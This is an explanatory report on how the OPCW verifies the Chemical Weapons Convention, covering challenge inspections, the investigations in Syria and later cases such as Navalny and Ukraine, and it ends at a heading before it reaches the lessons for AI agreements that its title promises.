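# How the OPCW investigated Syria's chemical weapons without a challenge inspection, and what this suggests for AI agreements

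## What can a state do under the Chemical Weapons Convention when it doubts another?

The Chemical Weapons Convention is a treaty that bans the development, production, stockpiling, transfer and use of chemical weapons and requires its members to destroy any they hold. It entered into force in April 1997. According to the encyclopedia entry *Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons*, it has 193 member states, including every member of the United Nations except Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty. Its inspectors visit military and industrial sites, monitor the destruction of weapons and investigate claims that they have been used.

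Syria joined the Convention in the autumn of 2013, during a civil war and a few weeks after a nerve-agent attack near its capital had killed hundreds of people. Other members soon doubted that it had declared everything, and reports of new attacks kept coming. The Convention allows any member that has such doubts to demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" of another, but no member has ever done so. The OPCW instead investigated Syria through bodies created for the purpose. Their record is relevant to proposals for international agreements on artificial intelligence, because the parties would also have to deal with a member whose declarations the others do not believe.

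The treaty's own machinery has to come first, because the Syrian bodies borrowed some parts of it and stood in for others.

### What members declare, and to whom

The official text of the treaty, the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one) unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and the type and quantity fit that purpose. Munitions and equipment designed to spread such chemicals also count. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, medicine, research, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. Chlorine that a waterworks may lawfully hold would be a weapon in a barrel meant for an attack on a village. Ralf Trapp, a chemist who advised the treaty's negotiators and then spent 13 years in senior posts at the OPCW, points out in *Compliance Management Under the Chemical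 Weapons Convention* (2019) that the definition also covers chemicals nobody has made yet. Because the definition is so broad, a doubt about a state is often a doubt about its intentions, which inspectors can assess only indirectly, through quantities, equipment and paperwork.

Three organs run the OPCW under Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The highest is the Conference of the States Parties, which meets once a year and gives every member one vote. It decides matters of substance by consensus if it can. Otherwise, the chair defers the vote for 24 hours, after which two thirds of the members present and voting are enough. The Executive Council supervises the daily work. The Conference elects its 41 members for two-year terms, using regional quotas that favour states with a large chemical industry. The Council's decisions on matters of substance need two thirds of its full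 membership, or 28 votes. The Technical Secretariat is the professional staff, including the inspectors, under a Director-General. Its members may not take instructions from any government.

The Secretariat must inform the Council when its verification work raises doubts about a state's compliance that it has failed to resolve with that state. This duty mattered a great deal in Syria's case. Only a member state, not the Secretariat, can demand a challenge inspection.

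All of the Secretariat's checks start from what states report about themselves. Within 30 days of the treaty taking effect for it, a state must declare under Article III whether it has chemical weapons and, if so, what they are, how much it has and exactly where they are. It must also declare every production facility it has had since 1 January 1946, any transfers of weapons or production equipment since that date, and the laboratories and test sites it built or used mainly to develop chemical weapons. It must submit a general plan for destroying the weapons and production facilities. The state may leave out weapons it buried before 1977 or dumped at sea before 1985. Members also make separate declarations every year about their civilian chemical industry. For these, the treaty sorts the chemicals of most concern into three lists, called Schedules, with the strictest controls on Schedule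 1.

Inspectors then check declared weapons stocks and production plants systematically, on site and with monitoring instruments, until the owner has destroyed them. In industry they rely on data and occasional visits. Trapp explains that the OPCW could not simply copy nuclear safeguards, under which inspectors keep strict accounts of material, because there are too many chemicals in too many lawful uses. Outside the weapons stocks, inspectors therefore have to work with risk assessment and spot checks. On site they examine buildings and equipment, interview staff, read records, take photographs and collect samples. The samples can go to a network of designated laboratories outside the OPCW, which must take part in regular proficiency tests to keep their status, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025).

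A routine inspector may well find errors in what a state declared about a site, but she will not come across sites the state left out. An incomplete declaration is also weak evidence of cheating by itself, because many honest states have filed late or badly. Trapp reports that almost a third of the initial declarations were still missing at the end of 1999, often because governments lacked the necessary laws or expertise. The OPCW treated these cases as "implementation deficiencies" and sent help, avoiding the word "non-compliance" so as not to create political animosity.

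### Asking for an explanation

For more serious doubts, a state can start with Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*. In its mildest procedure, one state asks another a question. The other state has 10 days to send enough information to answer the doubt and to explain how the information does so. The two states may also agree to arrange an inspection between themselves.

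A state that prefers not to ask another directly, or is dissatisfied with the answer, can ask the Executive Council to seek clarification. The Council forwards the request within 24 hours, the other state again has 10 days to reply, and the Council passes the reply back within another 24 hours. If the requesting state finds the reply inadequate, it can have the Council ask again, and this time the Council may have the Director-General assemble a group of experts to examine all the available data and write a factual report. If the requesting state is still dissatisfied, it can call for a special session of the Council. If the doubt remains 60 days after the original request, or if the matter is urgent, it can also ask for a special session of the whole Conference, which needs the support of a third of the members. Either session may recommend any measures it thinks appropriate. A state under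 suspicion can also ask the Council to help clear its name.

None of these clarification procedures requires the suspected state to admit inspectors. The experts work from the information available to them, and that state decides how much to provide. States "should, whenever possible" try clarification first, but Article IX preserves their right to request a challenge inspection at any time.

### A challenge inspection, hour by hour

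Suppose state A believes state B is making nerve agent at an undeclared plant. A may demand an inspection of any facility or location on B's territory or under B's control, declared or not. It sends the request to the Executive Council and the Director-General at the same time. It would be prudent for A to ask the Director-General beforehand whether the Secretariat has a team ready.

Part X of the treaty's Verification Annex, *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what the request must contain. A must specify the country and the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the provisions it thinks B may be breaking, the information behind its suspicion, and its observer. A can supply the precise location later, if possible with coordinates to the nearest second and a diagram of the perimeter, but it must do so in time for the Director-General to pass the location on to B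 at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive. The Director-General acknowledges the request within an hour and helps A complete it if anything is missing.

A needs no majority in the Council for its inspection, but the Council can stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. To do so, three quarters of all its members must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. That means 31 of 41 votes, and A and B may not take part. If eleven members vote against the motion to stop it, abstain or are absent, the inspection goes ahead, and further discussion in the Council may not delay it.

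Meanwhile, the Director-General picks the team from a list of inspectors designated for this work, leaving out nationals of A and B, and turns A's request into an inspection mandate. Most of the later deadlines are counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry.

The parties must first settle the site's perimeter. The perimeter on A's diagram must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through existing security fences. B can accept it or propose another within 24 hours. B's alternative must contain the whole area A asked for, so B can keep the inspectors farther away for a while but cannot leave the suspicious building outside the perimeter. By hour 36, B must have brought the team to the agreed perimeter or, if there is no agreement, to its alternative. The two sides can negotiate there for up to 72 more hours. If they still disagree, B's alternative becomes the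 final perimeter.

No later than 12 hours after the inspection team arrives in the country, B must begin recording every vehicle that leaves the area by land, air or water, using traffic logs, photographs or video. It must hand over these records when the inspectors reach the perimeter. The inspectors then monitor the exits themselves. They may inspect departing vehicles, subject to B's right to protect secrets, and may walk the whole perimeter under escort to check that there is no other way out. They may also run monitoring instruments and take wipes and samples of air, soil and effluent in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter. They may not inspect anyone or anything going in, or search people leaving on foot or in private cars.

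B must let the team into the area that A requested within 108 hours of the team's arrival in the country. This allows up to 36 hours to reach the perimeter and 72 hours of argument there. With the minimum 12 hours of notice, an obstructive B can have five days between learning of the inspection and letting the first inspector in. In that time, someone could carry out a laboratory notebook or a few vials in a coat. It would be hard to remove a reactor vessel without it showing up in the exit records, and production on any scale would probably leave residues in drains and soil. So the procedure looks better suited to finding a factory than a small laboratory.

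Inspectors get access to declared sites much faster. The declared boundary normally serves as the perimeter, and B must bring the team to it within 24 hours. At weapons sites and industrial plants, the briefing and the discussion of the inspection plan may take no more than three hours before access begins. The slowest timetable applies to undeclared sites, where a cheating state would presumably do its banned work. This is probably because an undeclared site may be an air base or a weapons laboratory that has nothing to do with chemistry, and no government would have signed a treaty that gave foreigners immediate access to it.

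Once inside, the team has 84 hours unless B agrees to more. It must begin with the least intrusive methods that will work, and may collect only facts relevant to the suspicion in A's request.

### Managed access

The rules on managed access set out what B may hide in the meantime and what it must do in return. The inspectors and B negotiate how much access the team gets in each place, and B may take steps to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. Part X gives examples. B's staff may remove sensitive papers from offices, cover displays, stores and equipment, log off computers, and switch off instruments that show data. In a complex with many similar rooms or buildings, B may insist that the inspectors pick a certain number or percentage at random and inspect only those. In exceptional cases, B may admit only one inspector to a place.

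Random selection protects secrets without giving B control over what the inspectors see. If B has 20 storage bunkers and the inspectors may open five of their choice, B keeps the contents of the other 15 secret but does not know in advance which 15 they will be. If B had put chemical munitions in four of the bunkers, the inspectors would have a roughly 72 per cent chance of opening at least one of those four.

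B may cover things up, but it must make "every reasonable effort" to show by other means that anything to which it denies full access has nothing to do with the suspicion. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. It must allow the greatest degree of access it can, given any constitutional rules on property and searches, and it may not use national security as a pretext for concealing a violation. Whether an effort was reasonable is open to argument, and no one rules on it during the 84 hours. The inspectors can only record how much access and cooperation they received, and how far this let them do their job.

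To protect a company's recipes, B may limit the analysis of samples to whether they contain chemicals in the three Schedules or their breakdown products. Inspectors could then miss a toxic chemical outside the Schedules, even though the treaty's definition of a chemical weapon covers it. One such chemical is chlorine, which became one of the main chemical weapons in the Syrian war.

A's observer travels with the team unless B refuses the person A has chosen, in which case the final report must record the refusal. The observer may come to the perimeter, enter the site as far as B allows, stay in touch with A's embassy and make recommendations, which the inspectors may ignore. The team keeps the observer informed of its findings throughout. A pays for the observer's stay.

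The inspectors send the Director-General a preliminary report within 72 hours of returning. B sees a draft of the final report within 20 days of the end of the inspection and can ask the Secretariat to remove confidential material unrelated to chemical weapons. The final version is due within 30 days and goes to all members. The Council then considers whether B has broken the Convention, whether A's request fell within the Convention's scope, and whether A abused its right to request an inspection. If it finds abuse, it also considers whether A should pay some of the cost.

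The Council needed 31 votes to stop the inspection, but it needs 28 to conclude anything from it, so 14 members can prevent a finding against B. Trapp notes that the treaty is vague about who determines a violation. Some negotiators held that each state judges for itself, while others expected the Council to decide. He infers from the voting rules that the Council has the power to decide. He is surely right that both the text and the negotiating record treat the judgment as political, with inspectors supplying the facts.

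### When the claim is that somebody has used a weapon

A challenge inspection suits a suspicion about a particular place. To investigate a claim that someone has gassed a town, inspectors need to examine patients, interview witnesses and sample the soil quickly, because it loses evidence every day. The Convention sets out a separate procedure for such investigations in Part XI of its Verification Annex, *Investigations in Cases of Alleged Use of Chemical Weapons*.

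States can trigger an investigation of alleged chemical weapons use in two ways. Under Article X, a state that believes it has suffered a chemical attack, or is under threat of one, can ask the OPCW for help. The Director-General must open an investigation within 24 hours and report to the Council within 72 hours, with further periods of up to 72 hours if the work takes longer. The Council then meets within 24 hours and decides by simple majority, within another 24, whether to send more assistance. Under Article IX, any member can bring a challenge against any other. Only governments can invoke Article X, so in a civil war the people in a rebel-held town cannot use it, and a government that had gassed them would be unlikely to report itself. Another state would have to bring a challenge under Article IX.

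Part XI gives the investigators wide powers on paper. They have a right of access to all areas that the attack could have affected, and to hospitals, refugee camps and anywhere else they consider relevant. They may collect whatever samples they think necessary, from munition fragments and vegetation to blood and urine, and control samples from unaffected ground nearby. They may interview victims, eyewitnesses and medical staff, read medical histories and, where appropriate, take part in autopsies. The inspection has no 84-hour limit, and if they cannot reach a place safely, it is extended until they can. They send a first situation report within 24 hours of arrival, a preliminary report within 72 hours of their return and a final one within 30 days.

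Two short provisions at the end of Part XI became unexpectedly important in Syria. The first requires the team's report to include any information from its work that might help identify the origin of the weapons, such as impurities in a sample. This does not give the team a mandate to name the culprit, but it shows that the drafters did not mean to exclude the question of responsibility altogether. The second provides that when an attack involves a state outside the Convention or territory that no member controls, the OPCW works with the Secretary-General of the United Nations and puts its resources at his disposal if he asks.

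### What the members can do with a finding

If the Council concludes that there is enough evidence against a state to require an answer, it consults that state and asks it to fix the problem by a certain date. If the state misses the deadline, the Council can recommend that the Conference act under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, *Measures to Redress a Situation and to Ensure Compliance, Including Sanctions*. The Conference may restrict or suspend the state's rights and privileges under the treaty, such as its vote, until it complies. Article VIII does not allow any member to be expelled, which is reasonable because an expelled state would no longer have a duty to admit inspectors.

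If a violation could seriously damage the purpose of the Convention, the Conference may recommend "collective measures" to the members, in line with international law. The text does not define these measures, but Trapp adds that they cannot include force, which remains reserved for the UN Security Council. The Conference takes particularly grave cases to the UN General Assembly and the Security Council. If a case is also urgent, the Executive Council can take it there without waiting for the Conference. The heaviest penalties are therefore up to the Security Council, where five states, including Russia, hold a veto.

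### How Syria came in

None of this applied to Syria until September 2013, because it had not joined the convention. Before then, the OPCW could do little more than express concern, as the chair of its Executive Council did in March 2013. The chair's statement, which the Council later cited in the OPCW's *Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), expressed "deep concern" that someone might have used chemical weapons in Syria. The same month, Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, opened an inquiry on his own authority after the Syrian government asked him to investigate an incident at Khan al-Asal, near Aleppo. The Swedish scientist Åke Sellström led the inquiry, with inspectors on loan from the OPCW and experts from the World Health Organization.

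His team was already in Damascus when, early on 21 August, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin struck Ghouta, a belt of opposition-held suburbs around the city. Estimates of the dead range from several hundred to the US government's figure of 1,429. The inspectors reached the area within days, during local ceasefires. They conducted interviews, took blood and urine samples from survivors, collected soil samples and measured the rockets. On 16 September Sellström's team reported clear and convincing evidence that surface-to-surface rockets had delivered sarin. Its mandate did not include identifying who had fired them.

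By then the United States had threatened air strikes, and Russia, Syria's ally, had proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons instead. The two powers agreed on a framework in Geneva on 14 September, the day Syria deposited its instrument of accession. Five days later Syria gave the OPCW a first disclosure of its holdings. On 27 September the Executive Council met to adopt the terms. It invited Syria to attend although it was not yet a member, and recorded in the OPCW's report of the meeting (2013) that this set no precedent.

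The decision of that evening, EC-M-33/DEC.1, relied on the Convention's provision for states that join late. The Convention gave its original members ten years to destroy their stocks. It says only that states joining after that period must destroy their weapons as soon as possible, and it lets the Council set the order of destruction and the "procedures for stringent verification". The Council gave Syria seven days to supplement its disclosure, whereas the treaty allows 30 days for a declaration. According to the OPCW (2013), inspections were to start on 1 October and the whole programme was to be eliminated by mid-2014. The decision also set special inspection terms that went beyond the ordinary rules for declared sites. The Trench's *Draft decision of the OPCW Executive Council on Syrian CW destruction*, a commentary from the day of the meeting, noted that the OPCW thought the deadline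 achievable but would have to call back former staff and ask members for voluntary contributions.

Ban (2013), in *Letter dated 27 September 2013 from the Secretary-General*, forwarded the decision to the Security Council, which endorsed it the same night in resolution 2118 (UN Security Council, 2013). The Council also welcomed the US–Russian framework and made the destruction plan binding on Syria. It decided to impose measures under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which covers sanctions and force, if Syria did not comply, but this would have required a further resolution and therefore Russia's consent. According to the OPCW's *Detailed Requirements for the Destruction of Syrian Chemical Weapons* (2013), the Convention entered into force for Syria only on 14 October. Inspectors had by then been working in the country for two weeks. The ordinary treaty procedure would probably not have moved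 this fast. It did here because the United States and Russia wanted the same thing for a few weeks and the United States was ready to use force.

Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, most of them precursors in bulk storage, along with its production sites and some unfilled munitions. It destroyed the declared production and filling equipment by the end of October 2013, while inspectors watched. The chemicals were harder to destroy because nobody wanted to build a destruction plant in a war zone. Syrian trucks took most of them to the port of Latakia, and Danish and Norwegian cargo ships carried them out in batches between January and 23 June 2014. In the Mediterranean that summer, an American crew on the *Cape Ray*, a converted cargo ship, neutralised about 600 tonnes of the most dangerous material, including the mustard agent and the main precursor for sarin. Plants in Finland,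 Germany, Britain and the United States disposed of the rest and the waste. They finished in January 2016, a year and a half after the deadline.

The OPCW could then confirm that Syria had given up everything it had declared, but its staff had already spent most of two years asking the Syrian government about what the declaration left out.

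## Why has no state ever requested a challenge inspection, and what was used instead?

When Syria joined the Convention, members had had the right to demand a challenge inspection for 16 years, but none had used it. That was still true in July 2025, as the Director-General told the Executive Council in the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat’s Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025). Nor had any member requested an investigation of alleged use under the Convention's own procedure. There were many accusations in those years, but governments that believed another member was cheating made speeches, imposed sanctions, fired missiles or asked the OPCW for other help.

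### Ready, but never called

At their 2003 review conference, OPCW members asked the Secretariat to stay ready for a challenge inspection, and they have repeated the request since. In the year to July 2025, according to the OPCW, 13 inspectors went to Slovakia to practise reconnaissance, sampling and handling evidence around live chemical agents. Another 18 took a course in diplomatic negotiation, and 12 people learned about a kit for treating bullet wounds. The Secretariat also has a laboratory it can take into the field and a centre that follows deployed teams round the clock.

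The member governments have prepared less well. By the end of May 2025, 51 of the 193 had not designated a point of entry for inspectors and 107 had supplied no information about radio frequencies, although the treaty requires both. About a quarter had not met the requirement to give inspectors two-year visas. A state facing a challenge inspection could delay the inspectors for critical hours over such matters without refusing them anything. The Secretariat also loses experience because inspectors may serve for only seven years. In November 2024, the Conference let the Director-General start rehiring former inspectors.

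Practice challenge inspections have mostly been smaller than a real one would be. In 2002 Jonathan Tucker, a chemical weapons specialist at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, brought 28 experts to Washington to work through an invented case. Tucker (2002), in *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, notes that earlier trial inspections in Britain, India, Brazil and elsewhere had used teams of about ten. The invented case called for 30 inspectors, but the two airlines that flew to the country had room for only ten on each flight. The OPCW ran a simulated inspection at a chemical plant in Bangkok in 2011, which was still the most recent one in February 2021, according to Masterson's *Reinforcing the Global Norm Against Chemical Weapons Use*, a policy paper published that month by the Arms Control Association. Poor logistics might make the first inspection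 clumsy, but they hardly explain why no state has requested one.

### Iran, the early example

From early on, states accused each other of violating the Convention without requesting a challenge inspection. Tucker reports that by 2002 the United States had repeatedly accused Iran of violations. Iran denied them, and the United States never requested an inspection to settle the matter. The American claims were specific enough to check in principle. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, an article Greengarden wrote as a law student at Georgetown University, cites a US allegation from 2000 that Iran was still producing chemical weapons and held several thousand tonnes of agent. Cuba also accused the United States of violating the Convention at its base in Guantanamo Bay, but did not request an inspection there.

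In January 2002 John Bolton, then the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that challenge inspections might sometimes be the best way to resolve doubts. He complained that some members wrongly treated them as an abuse of political power. This looked like the most likely moment for a first request, because the United States was making accusations, had large intelligence services and had just defended the procedure in public, but no request came.

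### What holds accusers back

Greengarden reports that, in the Iranian case, Tucker suspected Washington was unwilling to reveal the intelligence that a request would have to include. In the case used at Tucker's workshop, the evidence was a paediatrician's conversation with a chemical worker, an intercepted telephone call between two plant managers and infrared pictures of a factory running at night. A government that submitted such material would reveal to the suspect which telephones it listened to and endanger the chemical worker. Other members would have little reason to believe a vague summary.

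Greengarden thinks this problem had largely disappeared by the time of the Syrian war, because victims had posted thousands of videos of attacks. He is right that nobody needed secret sources to show that there was something to investigate. But footage of an attack does not show which laboratory made the gas, or whether the cylinders are still there. To choose a building to inspect, the accuser would still need good, and probably secret, intelligence.

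Accusers also have reason to fear an inspection that finds nothing. Greengarden cites Masahiko Asada, a professor of international law in Kyoto, who warned that a suspect might use an inspection to proclaim its innocence while others still doubted it. This worry is realistic because an obstructive state can gain five days before it lets inspectors in. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find evidence as plain as filled munitions, and might instead find a pattern of anomalies that the Council could argue about. Greengarden replies that the treaty sets no limit on repeated requests. That is true, but if the first inspection found nothing, the Council could easily judge a second request to be an abuse.

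Asada also worries about retaliation, since a state under challenge could demand an inspection of its accuser. Greengarden proposes that several states make the request together so that none of them stands out, and he expects the Council to block a retaliatory request as frivolous. His own count casts doubt on that expectation. Eleven members are enough to keep the Council from stopping an inspection, and he counts twelve that would probably have supported an inspection of Syria. But eleven members friendly to Syria, or merely reluctant to take sides within 12 hours, would protect a Syrian request against the United States in the same way.

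It is less clear how much a retaliatory inspection would harm the inspected state. John Walker of the British Foreign Office told Tucker's workshop that Britain had inspected its own sites and found that no building was too sensitive to allow some form of access, provided the hosts prepared carefully. A government with many secret programmes may still not want to test this with inspectors it did not choose.

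Given the same arithmetic, the prospect of a Council vote to stop an inspection is not what deters accusers. Russia, the OPCW member with the most obvious interest in stopping one, is not on the Council. In November 2026 it failed for the fourth time in a row to win a seat, with 46 votes against 117 for Poland and 111 for Estonia, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Росія вчетверте поспіль не отримала місце у Виконавчій раді*. What happens after an inspection is more discouraging. A minority of the Council can prevent a finding and Russia can veto the heaviest penalties in the UN Security Council, so an accuser may reasonably doubt that it would gain much from being proved right.

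Danger on the ground was a serious obstacle in Syria. In April 2018, explosives, a hostile crowd and other security risks kept OPCW investigators out of Douma, a town near Damascus, for almost a week after they came to investigate the attack there. But danger cannot explain why the United States did not request a challenge inspection in Iran in 2002, because there was no fighting there.

Members also disagree about what a state must do before requesting a challenge inspection. China, Iran and Russia have argued that it must first exhaust every form of consultation, but the European Union disagrees. The EU's reading is the better one, and the drafting history supports it. Greengarden recounts that an early draft said states "shall" make every effort to clarify a doubt first, and that the negotiators softened this to "should, whenever possible". Even so, the dispute lets an accused state argue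 about procedure instead of the allegations against it.

Finally, the absence of past requests may itself have discouraged new ones. Tucker writes that officials and analysts were already worried in 2002 that the procedure would lose all political credibility unless a state used it soon. Greengarden quotes his further warning that the burden of proof on a requesting state would grow the longer the procedure went unused. This cannot explain the first few years, before a pattern of disuse had formed, but it is plausible for later years, because any accuser would have had to explain why its case was the first in the treaty's history to deserve a challenge inspection. The explanation is hard to test, since governments seldom say why they did not make a request.

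The worries about intelligence and about an ambiguous outcome seem to be the most important reasons, because they apply to Iran, Syria and Russia. In each case, an accuser also had alternatives with fewer drawbacks. The Director-General gave a similar explanation in 2025, writing that the drafters had had a different political and security environment in mind, and that members had since asked the Secretariat for operations tailored to the case.

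### The special terms for Syria

At least on paper, other members did not need a challenge inspection under Article IX to get inspectors into a suspicious building in Syria. The Executive Council's decision of September 2013, which the Security Council endorsed in resolution 2118, obliged Syria to give OPCW personnel an immediate and unfettered right to inspect any site in the country. It also provided for the inspection of any further site that a member state identified as part of the Syrian chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General judged the inspection unwarranted or consultations settled the matter first.

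Under this power, the Director-General alone could screen out a request, which under Article IX takes a three-quarters majority of the Council. There was no long negotiation over a perimeter and no 84-hour limit, and Syria owed "unfettered" access, which is more than a state owes under the managed access rules of a challenge inspection. However, the accusing state had no observer, and there was no system for monitoring exits, both of which come with a challenge. The power also covered only sites connected with Syria's programme, whereas a challenge can concern any possible breach of the Convention.

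It is unclear whether any member ever used the clause to name a site. The decision has not lapsed, and in May 2026 the Director-General was still sending the Council the monthly reports that the decision requires (OPCW, *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme*, 2026). Yet in November 2016, when the Council wanted regular inspections of two Syrian research centres, it adopted a new decision. Its members apparently preferred a new mandate to a general right that Syria could interpret in its own way. One of those centres became the subject of the most detailed argument anyone has made for a challenge inspection in Syria.

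### Would a challenge inspection of Barzah have been better than missiles?

On 14 April 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, the United States, France and Britain fired more than 100 missiles at three Syrian sites, including 76 at the Barzah research centre outside Damascus. Barzah belonged to the Scientific Studies and Research Centre, which the US Treasury described as the government agency responsible for developing non-conventional weapons. Greengarden argues that the three governments should have requested a challenge inspection of Barzah instead. They had enough information to target particular buildings, so they could have given the coordinates in a request.

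OPCW inspectors had already visited Barzah. The Council's November 2016 decision called for inspections there twice a year, with sampling and unfettered access to every building and room. In March 2018 the Director-General reported on the two most recent visits, the later one in November 2017. The samples had shown no scheduled chemicals, and the inspectors had seen nothing inconsistent with the Convention. After the strikes, scientists from the centre told reporters that it had worked on medicines, and one picked up an antivenom package from the ground for a television crew.

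Greengarden gives good reasons not to rely too heavily on these results. The Secretariat told Syria on 19 January 2017 that the first inspection would start on 29 January. Two days before the team was due to leave, Syria asked for a postponement on security grounds, and it did not let the inspectors visit until 25 February. This gave Syria more than five weeks to remove any evidence. The inspectors did not see all areas on that first visit, and the Director-General's report did not explain why. Later reports were vague about what the laboratories had tested for and how much access the team had obtained.

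A challenge inspection would have improved on this in some respects. Syria would have had days instead of weeks, and an American observer could have followed the inspectors' work. Syria would also have had to log vehicles leaving the site, but it could have removed a few cylinders on the first night, before it had to start keeping the log.

Greengarden has cylinders in mind. He considers it highly likely that Barzah held some chemical that the treaty does not list, such as chlorine. He bases this on drug makers' wide use of chlorine and its role in most of the attacks in Syria, but neither is evidence about Barzah itself. Even if he was right, a challenge inspection would have been a poor way to show it. Syria could have excluded chlorine from the sample analysis, and a pharmaceutical laboratory can easily explain why it has some. The inspectors would have needed to find far more chlorine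 than the laboratory could use, or records connecting it with the bombs.

The problem at Barzah was Syria's lack of cooperation, not the inspectors' access rights. On paper, the 2016 decision gave inspectors more access than managed access would have, yet they still did not see everything. A challenge inspection under Article IX also depends on the inspected state's cooperation. Greengarden concedes that Syria might have refused to negotiate a perimeter or admit the team, and that this would have damaged the procedure for later cases.

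His argument about the strikes is stronger. American missiles hit the Shayrat air base in April 2017, after a sarin attack, but aircraft were taking off from it again within hours. After the 2018 strikes, US officials believed that Syria still had a large quantity of chemical weapons elsewhere. The Pentagon had described the 2018 strikes as a response to the continued use of chemical weapons, so they were meant to punish and deter, which no inspection can do. They were clearly worse than an inspection for finding out what was in the Barzah buildings, because they destroyed the buildings.

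The most likely outcome of a challenge inspection seems to have been a third clean result. The episode also suggests that accusers may fear such results too much. Two clean inspections did not end American, French or British suspicions about Barzah, although they gave critics of the strikes a good argument.

### Inspectors by invitation

Outside Syria, governments have mostly relied on the technical assistance visit. A state that believes someone has used a chemical weapon on its territory can ask the Secretariat for help under Article VIII. The OPCW then sends experts to collect samples, or checks samples the state already has, and passes them to its designated laboratories. Because the inspected state is also the one that asked, the Council does not vote, nobody argues about a perimeter, and no state has to disclose secret intelligence. The OPCW lists Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and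 Britain among the countries where it has carried out such special operations in the past decade.

The best-known British case is the poisoning of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in Salisbury in March 2018. The OPCW analysed samples and confirmed that the poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents first developed in the Soviet Union. A British woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died from the same attack. Britain blamed Russia, but as Masterson points out, the OPCW never formally investigated Russia. The OPCW's visit led the treaty's members to agree to add Novichok agents to Schedule 1, a change that took effect in June 2020.

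Two months later the Russian opposition politician Alexei Navalny fell ill on a domestic flight in Russia. After he was flown to Germany for treatment, the German government asked the OPCW for help, and the OPCW again confirmed a Novichok agent. Germany could invite the OPCW to examine Navalny and his blood, but it could not admit inspectors to Russia, where the aeroplane, the hotel and any laboratory that might have made the poison were. Russia wrote to the OPCW about experts who might support a Russian investigation. Masterson doubted that such an investigation would ever implicate the Russian state, which seems fair.

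In a technical assistance visit, the OPCW therefore identifies the substance but leaves the host government to decide who used it, which the government has usually done already. This has started to change in Ukraine. In November 2024 the OPCW reported that samples from a trench in the Dnipropetrovsk region contained CS, a riot control agent that police may use but that the treaty forbids as a method of warfare. By March 2026 the Secretariat had promised technical expertise to help Ukraine identify those responsible, according to the UK government's *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW*.

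Ukraine published a national report in November 2026, which concluded that Russian forces were using riot control agents on the battlefield. Britain praised the report that month in the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, and said the Secretariat had found that the report's methodology met the OPCW's own standards. Britain is an ally of Ukraine, and approving the method is not the same as approving the conclusion. Britain evidently recognised this difference, since it called for the OPCW to identify the perpetrators independently as the next step. Masterson had made the same distinction five years earlier, when she wrote that helping a state to assign blame was very different from an impartial investigation.

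Russia has tried to use the same instrument. On 21 July 2025 its ambassador to the OPCW announced that Moscow had requested a technical mission under Article VIII to help investigate the use of toxic chemicals in the conflict zone, according to TASS's *Russia says OPCW smear campaign against it has no basis*. Russia accuses Ukraine of using riot control agents and chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War. Sixteen months later the experts had not come and Moscow was hoping for a visit in 2027, according to Fenin's *Следствие везли* (*Izvestia*, 2026), in which commentators blamed Western obstruction. The location of the sites may be part of the difficulty. A technical assistance visit takes place on the requesting state's territory, so if the sites are in occupied Ukraine, a team that came at Russia's invitation would seem to accept Russia as the host.

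### Questions and answers under Article IX

States have used the milder parts of Article IX, and the results help explain why accusers expect little from formal procedures. In October 2021, a group of about 45 countries led by Britain put questions directly to Russia about the poisoning of Navalny. Russia replied with a diplomatic note and two attachments, which the OPCW (2021) circulated, and asked the Secretariat to send copies to Britain, Germany, France and Sweden. Both sides followed the procedure, but it did not settle the dispute, and Britain was still listing the poisoning among Russia's violations in November 2026.

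Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. On 14 February 2026, Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden announced that samples from his body contained epibatidine, a poison found in the skin of South American frogs. They sent the Director-General a joint letter the same day, which Britain had circulated through the OPCW's *Request for Circulation of a Document at the 111th Session* (2026). Russia rejected the accusation and argued that the OPCW should not discuss toxins because they belonged under the Biological Weapons Convention. According to The Insider's *Россия направила в ОЗХО ноту, в которой отвергает обвинения*, chemists can also synthesise epibatidine. Russia's legal argument is weak either way, because the Chemical Weapons Convention covers toxic chemicals whatever their origin and lists two natural toxins, ricin and saxitoxin, in Schedule 1.

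On 5 March 2026 the same five states took the next step and asked the Executive Council to obtain clarification from Russia. The request probably concerned epibatidine. Russia answered on 13 March, within the 10 days allowed. France sent a further letter on the subject on 4 May, which the chair of the Council circulated in the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524 (dated 4 May 2026)* (2026). The accusers could still request a challenge inspection, but it is not obvious what inspectors would look for, or in which building, two years after a death in an Arctic prison.

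In July 2026 Russia's ambassador also complained to the Council that Germany and other Western states had never answered Russian questions under Article IX about chemical incidents that Ukraine had reported, according to Mail.ru's *Запад не хочет реагировать на запрос РФ о химических инцидентах на Украине*. If so, Russia could have asked the Council to obtain the answers, as the Europeans did. Both sides seem to use the procedure partly to build a record against each other.

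### Should somebody go first?

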